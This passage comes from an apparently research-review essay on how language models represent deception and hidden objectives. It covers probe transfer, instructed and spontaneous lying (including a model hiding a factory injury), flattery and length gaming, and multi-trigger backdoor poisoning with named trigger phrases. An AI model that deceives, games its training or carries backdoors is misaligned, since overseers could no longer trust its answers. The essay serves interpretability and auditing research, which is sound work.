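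Nobody could obtain the 0.797 in practice, because choosing the probes required the correct labels for every dataset. Luck is not the main explanation for the higher score, although the highest of 16 scores will beat a typical one even if the probes differ only by luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half, their choice came first 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. The comparison with 0.721 is a bigger problem, because the researchers selected that probe using 50 examples from each of only three datasets. Some of the gap between the two figures therefore reflects the extra information used to choose the probes behind the 0.797. A fairer comparison would use the single probe with the highest mean over all ten datasets, since choosing it would require the same labels.

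A synthetic test comes closer to showing that an auditor could choose the right probe in advance. For each of the 16 types, Natarajan and colleagues prompted the model both to deceive in that way and not to, using different wording from the training prompts. The matching probe was among the three best for its type in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the general probe in 12. This suggests the probes are partly specific, but many non-matching probes also scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, and the researchers acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a shared intention to deceive.

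The correlations between the probes' scores also suggest fewer than 16 mechanisms, because the types fall into a few overlapping families. Scores for six of the types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. In a second group of six, which included concealment, overt lies and partial truths, the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.90. Backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence formed a third group, and counterfeiting was the only type that fell outside all three.

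### What the choice of prompt explains

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token selections, then calculated how much of the spread in AUROC each choice explained. The prompt accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt accounted for 71.0%.

These percentages are not evidence that kinds of deception are separate, because prompts could matter just as much if there were only one deception direction and some prompts brought it out better than others. Separate directions would produce an interaction, in which a prompt that works well on one dataset works badly on another. There is some evidence of this. Probes for pressured dishonesty do best on the MASK questions, and probes for concealment do best when models deliberately underperform, although the best score on underperformance was only 0.657.

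One example suggests why the general probe does so badly on MASK. The prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model tells the truth, but the general probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies correctly classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may detect the model departing from its role, while the overt-lie probe depends more on whether the statement is correct. If so, the two directions would differ because one of them mostly measures something other than deception, not because the model has two kinds of deception.

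The best evidence that each dataset has its own direction may be the performance of probes trained on that dataset. These probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, far above most of the type-specific probes. But the dataset-specific probes could also have learned any incidental difference between the honest and deceptive answers in their dataset, so their success sets an upper limit on how much of the signal concerns deception.

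### Four hypotheses about deception

Before collecting data, Kumar set out four possible explanations of how probes work and wrote down what each predicted. Deception might have a single direction. It might occupy a subspace of several directions, or a cone, which is like a subspace except that the opposite of a deceptive direction isn't also deceptive. Or the probes might only detect how uncertain the model is about its next token.

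The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and three datasets of 2,000 examples each. In the first dataset, the model gives false answers to factual questions because the prompt tells it to. In the second, it plays a deceptive character. The third comes from MASK. Probes scored at least 0.98 in every case when tested on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. Kumar predicted that if deception had a single direction, the probes would also score at least 0.90 on the other two datasets.

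| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers → roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False answers → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay → false answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → false answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

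None of the 24 transfers reached 0.90. The uncertainty hypothesis also failed, since adjusting for uncertainty lowered the probes' AUROC by at most 0.004. Kumar concludes that deception has no single direction and that its different types occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow.

### One component is not one direction

Kumar's other argument against a single direction uses *principal components*, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A probe using only the first component scored between 0.609 and 0.804 on the false-answer data. With the first five components, it scored between 0.908 and 0.990, which Kumar takes as evidence that deception needs several dimensions.

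But a linear probe reads one direction however many components it uses. If p₁ to pₖ are the components and c₁ to cₖ the weights that the probe gives them, its score for an activation h is, apart from a constant,

c₁(p₁·h) + … + cₖ(pₖ·h) = (c₁p₁ + … + cₖpₖ)·h.

The bracketed expression on the right is a single vector. Each probe that scored 0.998 or more on the false-answer data used one such vector, so one direction is enough to detect deception within that dataset.

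The one-component test checks whether deception is the largest source of variation in the activations, and there is no reason it should be. Suppose the topic of the question moves the activations by ten units along one direction, and lying moves them by one unit along another with hardly any noise. The first component will then reflect the topic and not lying, even though a single direction separates lies from honest answers perfectly.

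In a further test, Kumar looked for components of the differences between deceptive and honest activations that stand out from chance, and found none, even within one dataset. Kumar infers that deception is spread over many weak features and has no coherent subspace. However, the test seems unable to produce any other result. Kumar set the chance level by randomly reversing some of the differences and computing the components again. Reversing a vector doesn't change the line it lies on, so the reversed data varies along the same lines as the original. The standard calculation also subtracts the average difference first, which removes more variation from the original data than from the reversed data. The original components are therefore very unlikely to exceed those of the reversed data. In all eight reported comparisons, the first component was equal to or slightly smaller than the chance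 level.

The transfer results are the strongest evidence against a single direction common to all three datasets, but they don't completely rule one out. Each probe learned from about 1,200 examples, fewer than the 2,560 to 5,376 dimensions of the three larger models, so many different directions would separate the training examples perfectly. Nothing in the fitting procedure favored a direction that also worked on the other datasets. A probe trained on all three datasets together might find a common direction that the separate probes missed, and broad training data has already improved lie probes' performance on trained goals.

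Kumar found something similar with writing style. When the 27-billion-parameter model wrote in styles such as pirate, poet and robot, a probe trained on plain text fell to a mean AUROC of 0.485. A probe whose training included four of the styles scored 0.983 on four others left out of its training. Part of the improvement came from reading layer 34 instead of layer 27, since the probe trained on plain text averaged about 0.92 at the later layer. Whether a probe transfers can therefore depend heavily on which layer it reads.

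Kumar checked whether mismatched layers explain why the probes fail to transfer between datasets. Retraining the probes at the layers best suited to the test data didn't help on average. The reported averages are hard to interpret, because they don't match the transfer matrix they summarise. For the largest model, Kumar gives a mean of 0.602 before retraining, but the six scores in the table average 0.418.

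### A reversed ranking

Independent directions should give transfer scores near 0.5. Probes trained on MASK score between 0.488 and 0.520 on the roleplay data at all four model sizes. This is the clearest sign of independence in the matrix, although probes trained on roleplay scored 0.797 and 0.854 on MASK in the two smaller models.

Kumar's lowest score, 0.147 for the false-answer probe on MASK, counts against independence because the probe ranks the examples in reverse. With its sign flipped, the same direction would score 0.853, about as high as the best transfer scores in the table.

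The pattern holds at other sizes. Reversing the sign gives 0.783 for the smallest model and 0.785 for the next, while the 12-billion-parameter model scores 0.753 without a reversal. The two datasets are therefore related about as strongly in all four models, but the sign of the relation changes. A representation of deception would be unlikely to change sign between models of the same family, but an incidental property of the answers, such as how assertive they sound, could easily change sign if models of different sizes write differently.

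Averaging probe scores can hide a direction that two datasets share with opposite signs. Scores of 0.15 and 0.85 have a mean of 0.50, the same mean as two probes that detect nothing, so Kumar's mean scores can't show that the datasets are geometrically separate. Researchers comparing hidden objectives would do better to report the score for each pair of datasets, along with the score after reversing the probe's sign.

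A more basic doubt concerns what these probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the false-answer examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe flagged these failed lies as reliably as the successful ones, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for both in the two models tested. The probe may be detecting an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out, but Kumar thinks it is more likely to be recognising the deceptive prompt. Poor transfer would then mean that the three datasets prompt the model in different ways, and would be little evidence of how the model represents deception.

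### Lying without being told to

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) examines lies that Llama 3.1 70B told with and without instructions to lie. In the spontaneous version, the prompt contained a fact and a reason to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard injured a worker, and reporting the fault would bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. In the instructed version, the prompt contained a fact and an order to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit.

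The mean-difference directions for spontaneous and instructed deception, measured over the answer tokens at layer 35, had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Random directions would give about 0.01, though that is a low standard, as explained earlier. In both settings the prompt states the truth and the deceptive answer contradicts it or leaves it out, so this mismatch could account for part of the overlap.

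Probes trained on spontaneous deception separated instructed deception from honesty almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when probes also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while one trained on spontaneous examples correctly labelled 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. A study that trained probes only on instructed lies could have concluded that models represent instructed fabrication and omission separately from the spontaneous kinds.

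Directions derived in one setting also changed fabrication in the other. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to the spontaneous scenarios raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 on a 0–100 scale. The direction derived from spontaneous fabrication raised it only to 45.9, and six random directions left it below 8. Subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered instructed fabrication from 91.0 to 37.8, while random directions left it above 82. An AI judge gave these scores, and its decisions about whether an answer was deceptive matched a human's more than 80% of the time.

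At the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604), and the spontaneous and instructed directions were almost at right angles (cosines of 0.05 and 0.01). Surprisingly, the directions from this token were still generally the best for steering. This may be because averaging over many prompts reveals a consistent shift that is too small to classify any single prompt but can change the answer when a large multiple of it is added.

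An auditor using only geometry and probing at this token would have concluded that the two kinds of deception were independent. The interventions suggest they are not, but the comparison isn't exact because the cosines are from layer 35 and the steering covered layers 19 to 32. The directions that steered the model may have overlapped more than those cosines indicate. Luikham also tested only one model, and mainly compared the same type of deception in two settings. Testing whether fabrication and omission are independent would require steering one with the direction for the other.

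### A hundred directions for one kind of lie

Independence can also mean that one kind of deception has many directions, any of which would be enough to detect it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two versions that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They then erased the difference between the two kinds of argument using iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly removes probe directions. This took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the larger ones.

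The number of rounds is an upper estimate at best, since this method can take many more rounds than there are directions. A single projection along the mean difference would show whether the hundred rounds reflect a hundred useful directions or mostly the method's inefficiency.

Even a hundred real directions would all belong to one task, so they would show that a deception signal has many copies or many parts, but not whether a second kind of deception uses the same ones. Boxo and colleagues also caution that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture true deception. In work on hidden objectives, removing one direction may leave a signal readable elsewhere, so a probe that still works after an ablation doesn't prove that the ablation removed the wrong direction.

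### Two gaming models that barely gamed

The studies so far compare kinds of lies. *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous submission from 2026, compares objectives trained into weights, so its design is closer to the question. It fine-tuned copies of a Qwen-3 model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were padded for length for one copy and contained added flattery for another, while a third copy learned from ordinary human preferences. The submission concludes that the length and flattery objectives use separate internal directions.

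The copies barely differed in behaviour on three standard benchmarks. Their average flattery scores were 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407, and the model trained to write at length produced answers only about 1% longer than the ordinary model's. A simpler explanation than the submission's is that the training had little effect. The submission instead presents the results as a danger, because standard tests can't detect the objectives. On a small set of handwritten prompts, the flattering model did score higher than the ordinary one, at 0.632 against 0.452, but the model trained to write at length again gave answers of nearly the same length as the ordinary model's. The results therefore provide some evidence of a flattery objective but hardly any of a length objective.

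Probes nevertheless identified the three copies with perfect or near-perfect accuracy at layer 6. They could do so without detecting any objective, because the copies process the same prompts with different weights, and the two gaming models were trained with larger adapters and higher learning rates than the ordinary one. Any consistent side effect of these differences would be enough to tell the models apart. Training another copy on harmless data with the gaming models' settings would have shown how much of the separation is due to gaming.

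The submission's main evidence for independence is that a probe trained to recognise the length model had near-zero accuracy on the flattering one. All the test examples came from a gaming model, so the probe must have labelled nearly all of them as ordinary, which shows only which side of its threshold they were on. If training moved each gaming model's activations the same distance from the ordinary model's, and the threshold lies halfway along the length model's shift, the flattering model will fall on the ordinary side whenever the cosine between the two shifts is below 0.5. Near-zero accuracy is therefore compatible with shifts that are at right angles, point in opposite directions, or overlap substantially.

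The two directions were 85.2° apart at layer 6 but only 17.1° apart (a cosine of 0.96) at layer 35, just before the output. Someone who looked only at the last layers would conclude that the two directions were almost the same.

Ablation didn't establish whether the directions are independent. Removing the flattery direction at layer 6 made the models produce strings of punctuation instead of coherent text, and the automatic scorer rated these as more flattering than their normal answers. Removing the length direction left flattery unchanged, as expected if the directions are independent, but this is weak evidence because the length model had shown almost no length gaming.

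### Lies on instruction and goals in the weights

The main objection to the case for independence is that most of the evidence for it comes from models that lie because a prompt tells them to. The model reads that prompt, and instructions to forge, evade or play a character will produce different activations for reasons unrelated to deception. A model trained to have a hidden objective has no such instruction for a probe to detect. The lie probe in the June study of hidden goals lost much of its accuracy when the researchers moved from instructed lies to trained ones, so results about one don't necessarily apply to the other.

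*AgentDecept* (2026) goes somewhat beyond instructed lying, using separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents under pressure. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on records of Google's Gemini acting as an agent, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those records. The result shows that a model reading a transcript can recognise falsification in it, but not how Gemini represents falsification.

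One argument for independence is that instructed lies all involve an explicit intention to deceive, so if even they have no common direction, goals acquired separately in training are less likely to share one. This argument is weaker because several of the failed transfers are reversals, which don't look like independence. Probes for specific types of lie also overlap in families, and directions from instructed lies can produce spontaneous lies.

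Kinds of deception, such as forgery and evasion, are also distinct from objectives, because a model could use either one for almost any goal. Two unrelated goals might therefore share a concealment signal if the model hides them in the same way, and a single goal might leave two different signals if the model sometimes lies about it and sometimes changes the subject. All eight organisms in the FIBS tests hide their goals by flatly denying them, which might take only one direction even in a model with sixteen separate directions for sixteen kinds of deception.

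## The case for partly overlapping objectives

Two hidden objectives will probably use some of the same parts of a network, because training reuses parts that the network already has. The objectives also require different behaviour, so they can't use those parts in exactly the same way. These are reasons to expect partial overlap in particular, although the idea can look like a compromise because almost any result between "separate" and "the same" fits it.

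This position predicts effects that the others don't. If two objectives need opposite values from a part they share, they interfere with each other, and removing one should improve the other. Independent objectives would not affect each other, and removing a feature that both rely on would harm both. The effects can also be unequal, as they were for the shared backdoor features. A model trained on both objectives should also do worse at each than a model trained on that objective alone, especially if it is small and has little capacity to represent them separately.

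Most studies relevant to these predictions involve objectives or values that nobody tried to hide, so they are evidence about how goals overlap but not about concealment.

### Two objectives in one reward model

The closest evidence comes from reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used a dataset of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained three reward models from each of six small pretrained models (the largest has 1.7 billion parameters): one on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both. The models trained on both have two objectives in a single network, and very little of the other evidence so far comes from such models. However, a reward model outputs only a score, not text that could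 deny an objective.

In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model, trained on both objectives, was less accurate on validation data than the single-objective models, by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. We would expect the gap to shrink as models grow if the objectives compete for limited capacity. Among the GPT-2 models, however, the gap was widest in the largest, where results also varied most between training runs.

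To see whether the objectives use the same parts of the model, Tanwar and Atanasova compared *neurons*, the individual units inside the feed-forward blocks. They averaged each neuron's activation over the data for one objective and assigned the top 10% to that objective. Of the neurons assigned to helpfulness, harmlessness or both, about 50% were assigned to both. The overlap was 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Random sets drawn from the whole network would overlap by only about 5%, so the selected neurons are presumably concentrated in a few layers.

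In the mixed model, setting the shared neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons that belonged to only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group has about twice as many neurons as either of the other groups, which could explain some of the difference. A bigger concern is that the selection method would put a neuron that is highly active in any conversation into both sets, and zeroing such a neuron would lower accuracy on every task. Comparing the sets with the most active neurons of the pretrained model would show how much of the overlap is related to the two objectives.

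The next experiment is more informative. Like Haseeb and Tahir, Tanwar and Atanasova used *activation patching*. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, once from the helpful model and once from the harmless one. If both objectives use these neurons in the same way, both patches should change the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction. If each objective uses them differently, the patches could have opposite effects. They scored each comparison +1 when the changes were in the same direction and −1 when they were in opposite directions.

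On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, the score they would get if the patches had opposite effects three times out of four. Random neurons and neurons that belonged to only one objective both scored +0.38, so the conflict seems specific to the shared neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.04 and random ones +0.09, which is little evidence of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives compete over the same neurons, but their results support this only on harmlessness tasks.

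### A shared neuron is not a shared feature

Two objectives can use the same neurons and still have independent directions. Suppose a model has two neurons. Objective A is stronger when both are more active, so its direction is (1, 1)/√2. Objective B is stronger when the first is more active and the second less active, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. The neuron overlap is 100%, but the cosine is 0. If B's direction were (−1, −1)/√2, the overlap would still be 100%, but the directions would be opposites.

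Setting both neurons to zero eliminates both objectives in either case, even though ablating A's direction in the first case would leave B untouched. Removing whole components can therefore make independent objectives look shared. Patching distinguishes the cases better because it changes the neurons' values without removing them. Haseeb and Tahir found nearly interchangeable attention heads, the opposite of the result from the reward models, so their fine-tunes seem to have shared more than the components themselves.

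Tanwar and Atanasova also report an effect that resembles the prediction about improvement. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmless model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. They infer that these neurons suppress helpfulness. But the harmless model preferred refusals almost every time. On a test called XSTest, it was right for 99% of the prompts that deserve a refusal and 6% of those that deserve an answer. After the ablation, it was right for 71% and 33%. Both figures moved towards the 50% that a model with no preference would score, so the ablation may only have weakened a bias towards refusal that produced wrong answers on some tasks. The model also had only one objective, so the experiment can't show two objectives interfering with each other.

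### Moral value that distorts grammar and price

An intervention on language models is a better example of removing one thing and improving another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently, and 68 more in which morality varied independently of the price of an object in the scene.

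People's ratings of morality and grammar for these sentences were uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave the sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although it contains no errors. Morality affected its price ratings more. When Qwen rated objects by themselves, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with their real prices. When the same objects appeared in a story about a good or bad deed, this fell to 0.24, and the price ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the deed. Grammar and price hardly affected the model's moral ratings, which closely matched people's.

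Cho and colleagues then computed a mean-difference direction for each kind of value and intervened on one layer at a time. Most of their reported results use double ablation, which subtracts the component along the direction twice, reversing it rather than removing it. Intervening on the morality direction made moral ratings less accurate, as expected, but made the other two kinds of rating more accurate. The correlation between Qwen's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of animals' sizes served as a control for a general effect on the model's ratings.

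Reversing a component wouldn't remove its influence if the model simply added some moral value to each grammar rating. It would instead make the model rate wicked sentences as more grammatical than virtuous ones, which is no more accurate. Reversal can help if the model also carries the moral information elsewhere, because the reversed component then cancels some of it. The grammar result doesn't depend on reversal, since Cho and colleagues report that ordinary ablation improved grammar ratings in the same layers.

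Intervening on the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse and moral ratings better in some layers. Intervening on the economic direction had no consistent effect even on economic ratings, so that test can't show whether economic value influences the others.

The geometry would not have predicted these effects reliably. Cho and colleagues measured how far each sentence's activation extended along the moral and economic directions. In Qwen, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 at layer 17. From layer 17 alone, one would have expected good deeds to lower the price ratings, but they raised them.

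Models that had only been pretrained already had the overlap, so an objective trained into such a model could inherit it. But the overlap does not always affect behaviour. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, rated grammar about as independently of morality as people did, although its internal measurements of the two were correlated. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept grammar and morality apart in their ratings.

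### Harm categories with a common core

Maruyama and Pace looked for a similar structure in how OLMo 3 7B represents harmful requests. Their report is exploratory and deserves modest weight, and an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing. For each of seven categories of harmful prompt, they computed a direction as the mean difference between that category and a set of harmless prompts. The directions for violence, financial crime, drugs and non-violent crime formed a tight cluster. Privacy violation was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the categories have a common component but do not all share a single direction.

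Some of the common component comes from the method. Every direction subtracts the same harmless average. Suppose the averages for violence, privacy and the harmless prompts are vectors v, p and s, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The two categories then have nothing in common, but

cos(v − s, p − s) = (s·s) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

Comparing several hidden objectives against one set of control answers could create the same false overlap. Using a separate set for each objective would avoid it.

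The model's training history supports this doubt. Maruyama and Pace measured the directions at 39 points in training, and the same clusters were partly visible before training, when the model's weights were random. Those early clusters must come from the wording of the prompts, because the model had not yet learned anything. Near the start of training, probes also had an AUROC of about 0.9, but only 0.6 to 0.8 when the test prompts used different vocabulary. The study did not ablate one category's direction and test another's, so it shows geometric overlap but does not establish functional overlap.

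### Personas that share part of their preferences

A model's preferences depend on the persona it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the same internal representation of preference across personas. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and calculated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations. They did this for the ordinary assistant and for six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty.

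A probe trained on the assistant might predict another persona's preferences only because the two personas have similar preferences. Gilg and colleagues therefore compared how well each probe's predictions correlated with the other persona's preferences against how well the two personas' preferences correlated with each other. The assistant's and evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15, but the assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. The probe's correlation was the higher of the two for all 42 ordered pairs of personas.

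The transfer was far from complete. Among the personas other than the assistant, a transferred probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona it was applied to, and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. So a probe seems to pick up both something the personas share and the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Training on several personas helped isolate the shared part. With the same number of tasks, the average transfer correlation rose from 0.49 for probes trained on one persona to 0.71 for probes trained on four.

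Different measurements of these personas would support different answers. The cosines between the personas' probe directions averaged only 0.09, which suggests that the directions are almost independent. Steering, however, suggests that the personas share a feature. When the researchers added the assistant's direction to one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other, the six personas chose the first task about 95% of the time on average, and about 5% of the time when the signs were reversed. The low cosines are probably the least informative of these results, because quite different probe directions can read the same information. The steering results are also limited, because a direction may be able to control a choice even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

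The common part seems to represent that the current persona favours a task, not what kind of task it is. Under the evil persona, for example, the assistant's probe scored harmful answers higher than harmless ones. Two hidden objectives could likewise share the mechanism that marks options as desirable but store separately which options to mark. A probe for that mechanism would also respond to the model's ordinary preferences, so it would not reveal that a goal was hidden.

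Gilg and colleagues also tested transfer to personas trained into the weights, which are closer to hidden objectives. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the comparison figure for all 11 LoRA-trained characters. One particularly relevant character was trained to hide malice in advice that looks helpful. Its preferences correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. The probe results use the best of five layers for each character, which inflates them somewhat.

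Gilg and colleagues got a different result with a larger model. When they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, transfer between it and the ordinary model was close to zero (−0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other). They suggest that fine-tuning may have installed partly separate preferences, or that personas are more separate in larger models. But for this result they don't report the comparison figure they used elsewhere. If the sadist's preferences were strongly opposed to the assistant's, a correlation of −0.10 could still mean that the probe detected something common to both.

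### Several triggers in one model

Backdoors let researchers study several hidden behaviours in one network. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative. They also trained the models to give a wrong label when a text contained "James Bond", "Martin King" or "Paris France". Each trigger's success rate in a model with all three was within 2 percentage points of its rate in a model with that trigger alone. The researchers infer that the triggers occupy separate regions inside the model.

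The experiments don't show this, because they included no probing or ablation of the activations. All three triggers are also meant to produce the same behaviour, so they cannot conflict. A model with three ways of recognising a trigger and one mechanism for giving the wrong label would produce the same success rates.

Another experiment in the same work suggests that some triggers do share an internal representation. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained models on the trigger "James Bond" together with either triggers whose tokens the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar", or less similar ones. The table shows how often parts of "James Bond" still worked as triggers in Llama 3.2 3B.

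| Text contains | Trained on "James Bond" alone | With similar triggers | With dissimilar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| "James" only | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 44% | 86% | 46% |

The dissimilar triggers hardly changed the response to fragments of "James Bond", while the similar ones broadened it a lot. Perhaps the model learned to respond to a class of short names. If so, the objectives overlap in how the model detects their triggers, and the amount of overlap depends on how similar the triggers are.

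The researchers also reset and retrained the feed-forward layers, which cut the backdoors' average success rate from 90% to 27%. This treated all the triggers at once, so it doesn't show whether removing one would affect the others. Bouger and colleagues tested that with eight backdoors in one model and found uneven effects. None of these backdoors is a goal that the model denies having.

### What separate models cannot show

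A limited search found no study that trains two or more hidden objectives into one model and then runs both transfer and cross-ablation tests, although one may exist. Results from separate models may not carry over, for several reasons.

Joint training can force a model to make distinctions that separate training never requires. The reward models' XSTest results are an example. A model should refuse some of the test's prompts and answer others that contain alarming words but are harmless.

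| Reward model | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when an answer is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% | 52% |
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% | 51% |
| Both | 86% | 64% | 75% |

Each single-objective model nearly always favours the same kind of response, so on average it does little better than guessing. Only the mixed model distinguishes usefully between the two kinds of prompt. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise the drawbacks of joint training, but here it also produced an ability that neither single-objective model had, so comparing those two models could not have revealed the ability's internal basis.

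Similarly, in the earlier example, a model that flatters and a separate model with a secret loyalty might each need only a general tendency to depart from honest answers. A single model with both goals would also need to represent when to pursue each, and those representations might be easy to separate.

Joint training could equally create overlap. Two models trained separately, each on one goal, might learn different ways to deny their goals. A model trained on both goals may need little further training to deny one once it has learned to deny the other, so it could end up with a single concealment signal that could not be predicted from the separate models.

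The amount of overlap may also depend on how often the goals are active together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that were rarely active at the same time could overlap with little interference. By the same reasoning, two goals that apply to different topics might overlap more than two goals that affect the same answers. Goals in separate models cannot be used to test this, because they are never active together.

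Adding two separately trained LoRA adapters to one base model does not fully solve the problem. If both adapters push the activations along a common direction, as in the earlier geometric example, their effects add up and may take the model beyond anything in its training. This interference would come from combining the adapters, and a model trained on both goals together might have learned to avoid it.

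## How far the training of the test models decides the result

Most of the directions compared so far come from models that researchers trained for these comparisons, and training changes a model in ways unrelated to its objective. The model picks up the topic and style of its training text, and it may become less fluent or give less confident factual answers. If these side effects account for most of the change in activations, the angle between the directions for two objectives mostly measures how much the side effects of the two training runs differ.

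### What narrow training leaves behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The set included models with false beliefs learned from synthetic documents, emergently misaligned models and Taboo models. The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

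These differences revealed the training topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the decoded words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI investigator with this information identified the broad objective in 91% of cases after sending the models five prompts, compared with 39% when it had fifty prompts but not the information.

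Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so a model can reduce its training error by constantly representing that topic. When the researchers replaced the activation along the trace with the original model's value, predictions got worse on the training data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

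Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace. For models trained on 40,000 documents about a false fact, adding 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the reduction may reflect weaker learning.

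### How the traces mislead in both directions

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's average activation by

d = g + t + f,

where g comes from the objective, t from the topic of the training data, and f from having been fine-tuned at all. Let different components be at right angles to one another.

Two objectives that rely on exactly the same feature have the same g. If g has length 1, f is zero, and the objectives' topic traces each have length 2 and are at right angles, the cosine between the two changes is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the objectives look almost independent. Two unrelated objectives can look almost the same. If each has its own g of length 1 and no topic trace, and they have a common f of length 2, their cosine is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

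Both kinds of trace occur in practice. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the change in activations in 20 Taboo models for each of several base models, and found it was roughly three to five times larger on Taboo prompts than on neutral ones. Prompts about an objective's own topic therefore tend to make objectives look separate. Neutral prompts only reduce this problem, since Minder and colleagues could identify the topic from activation changes on unrelated text.

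*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* provides evidence of a common shift. It trained models on synthetic documents to instil four of the AuditBench behaviours, including self-promotion and concern for animal welfare. After training, the models rated invented things that had nothing to do with the documents as more likely to be real. The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, and the trained versions gave it 53%. A linear truth probe's separation between real and invented things fell on average from 30.0 points to 9.7, with little difference between the four behaviours.

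This shift could easily be mistaken for a shared concealment signal, because it affects how the models represent truth and appears in all four whatever their objective. But it is probably specific to certain kinds of training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested 121 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B, and found that changes in misaligned behaviour varied widely between models and between subjects. On copyright, the fine-tunes of both base models became safer on average. These are changes in behaviour, so the activations might still have a common component.

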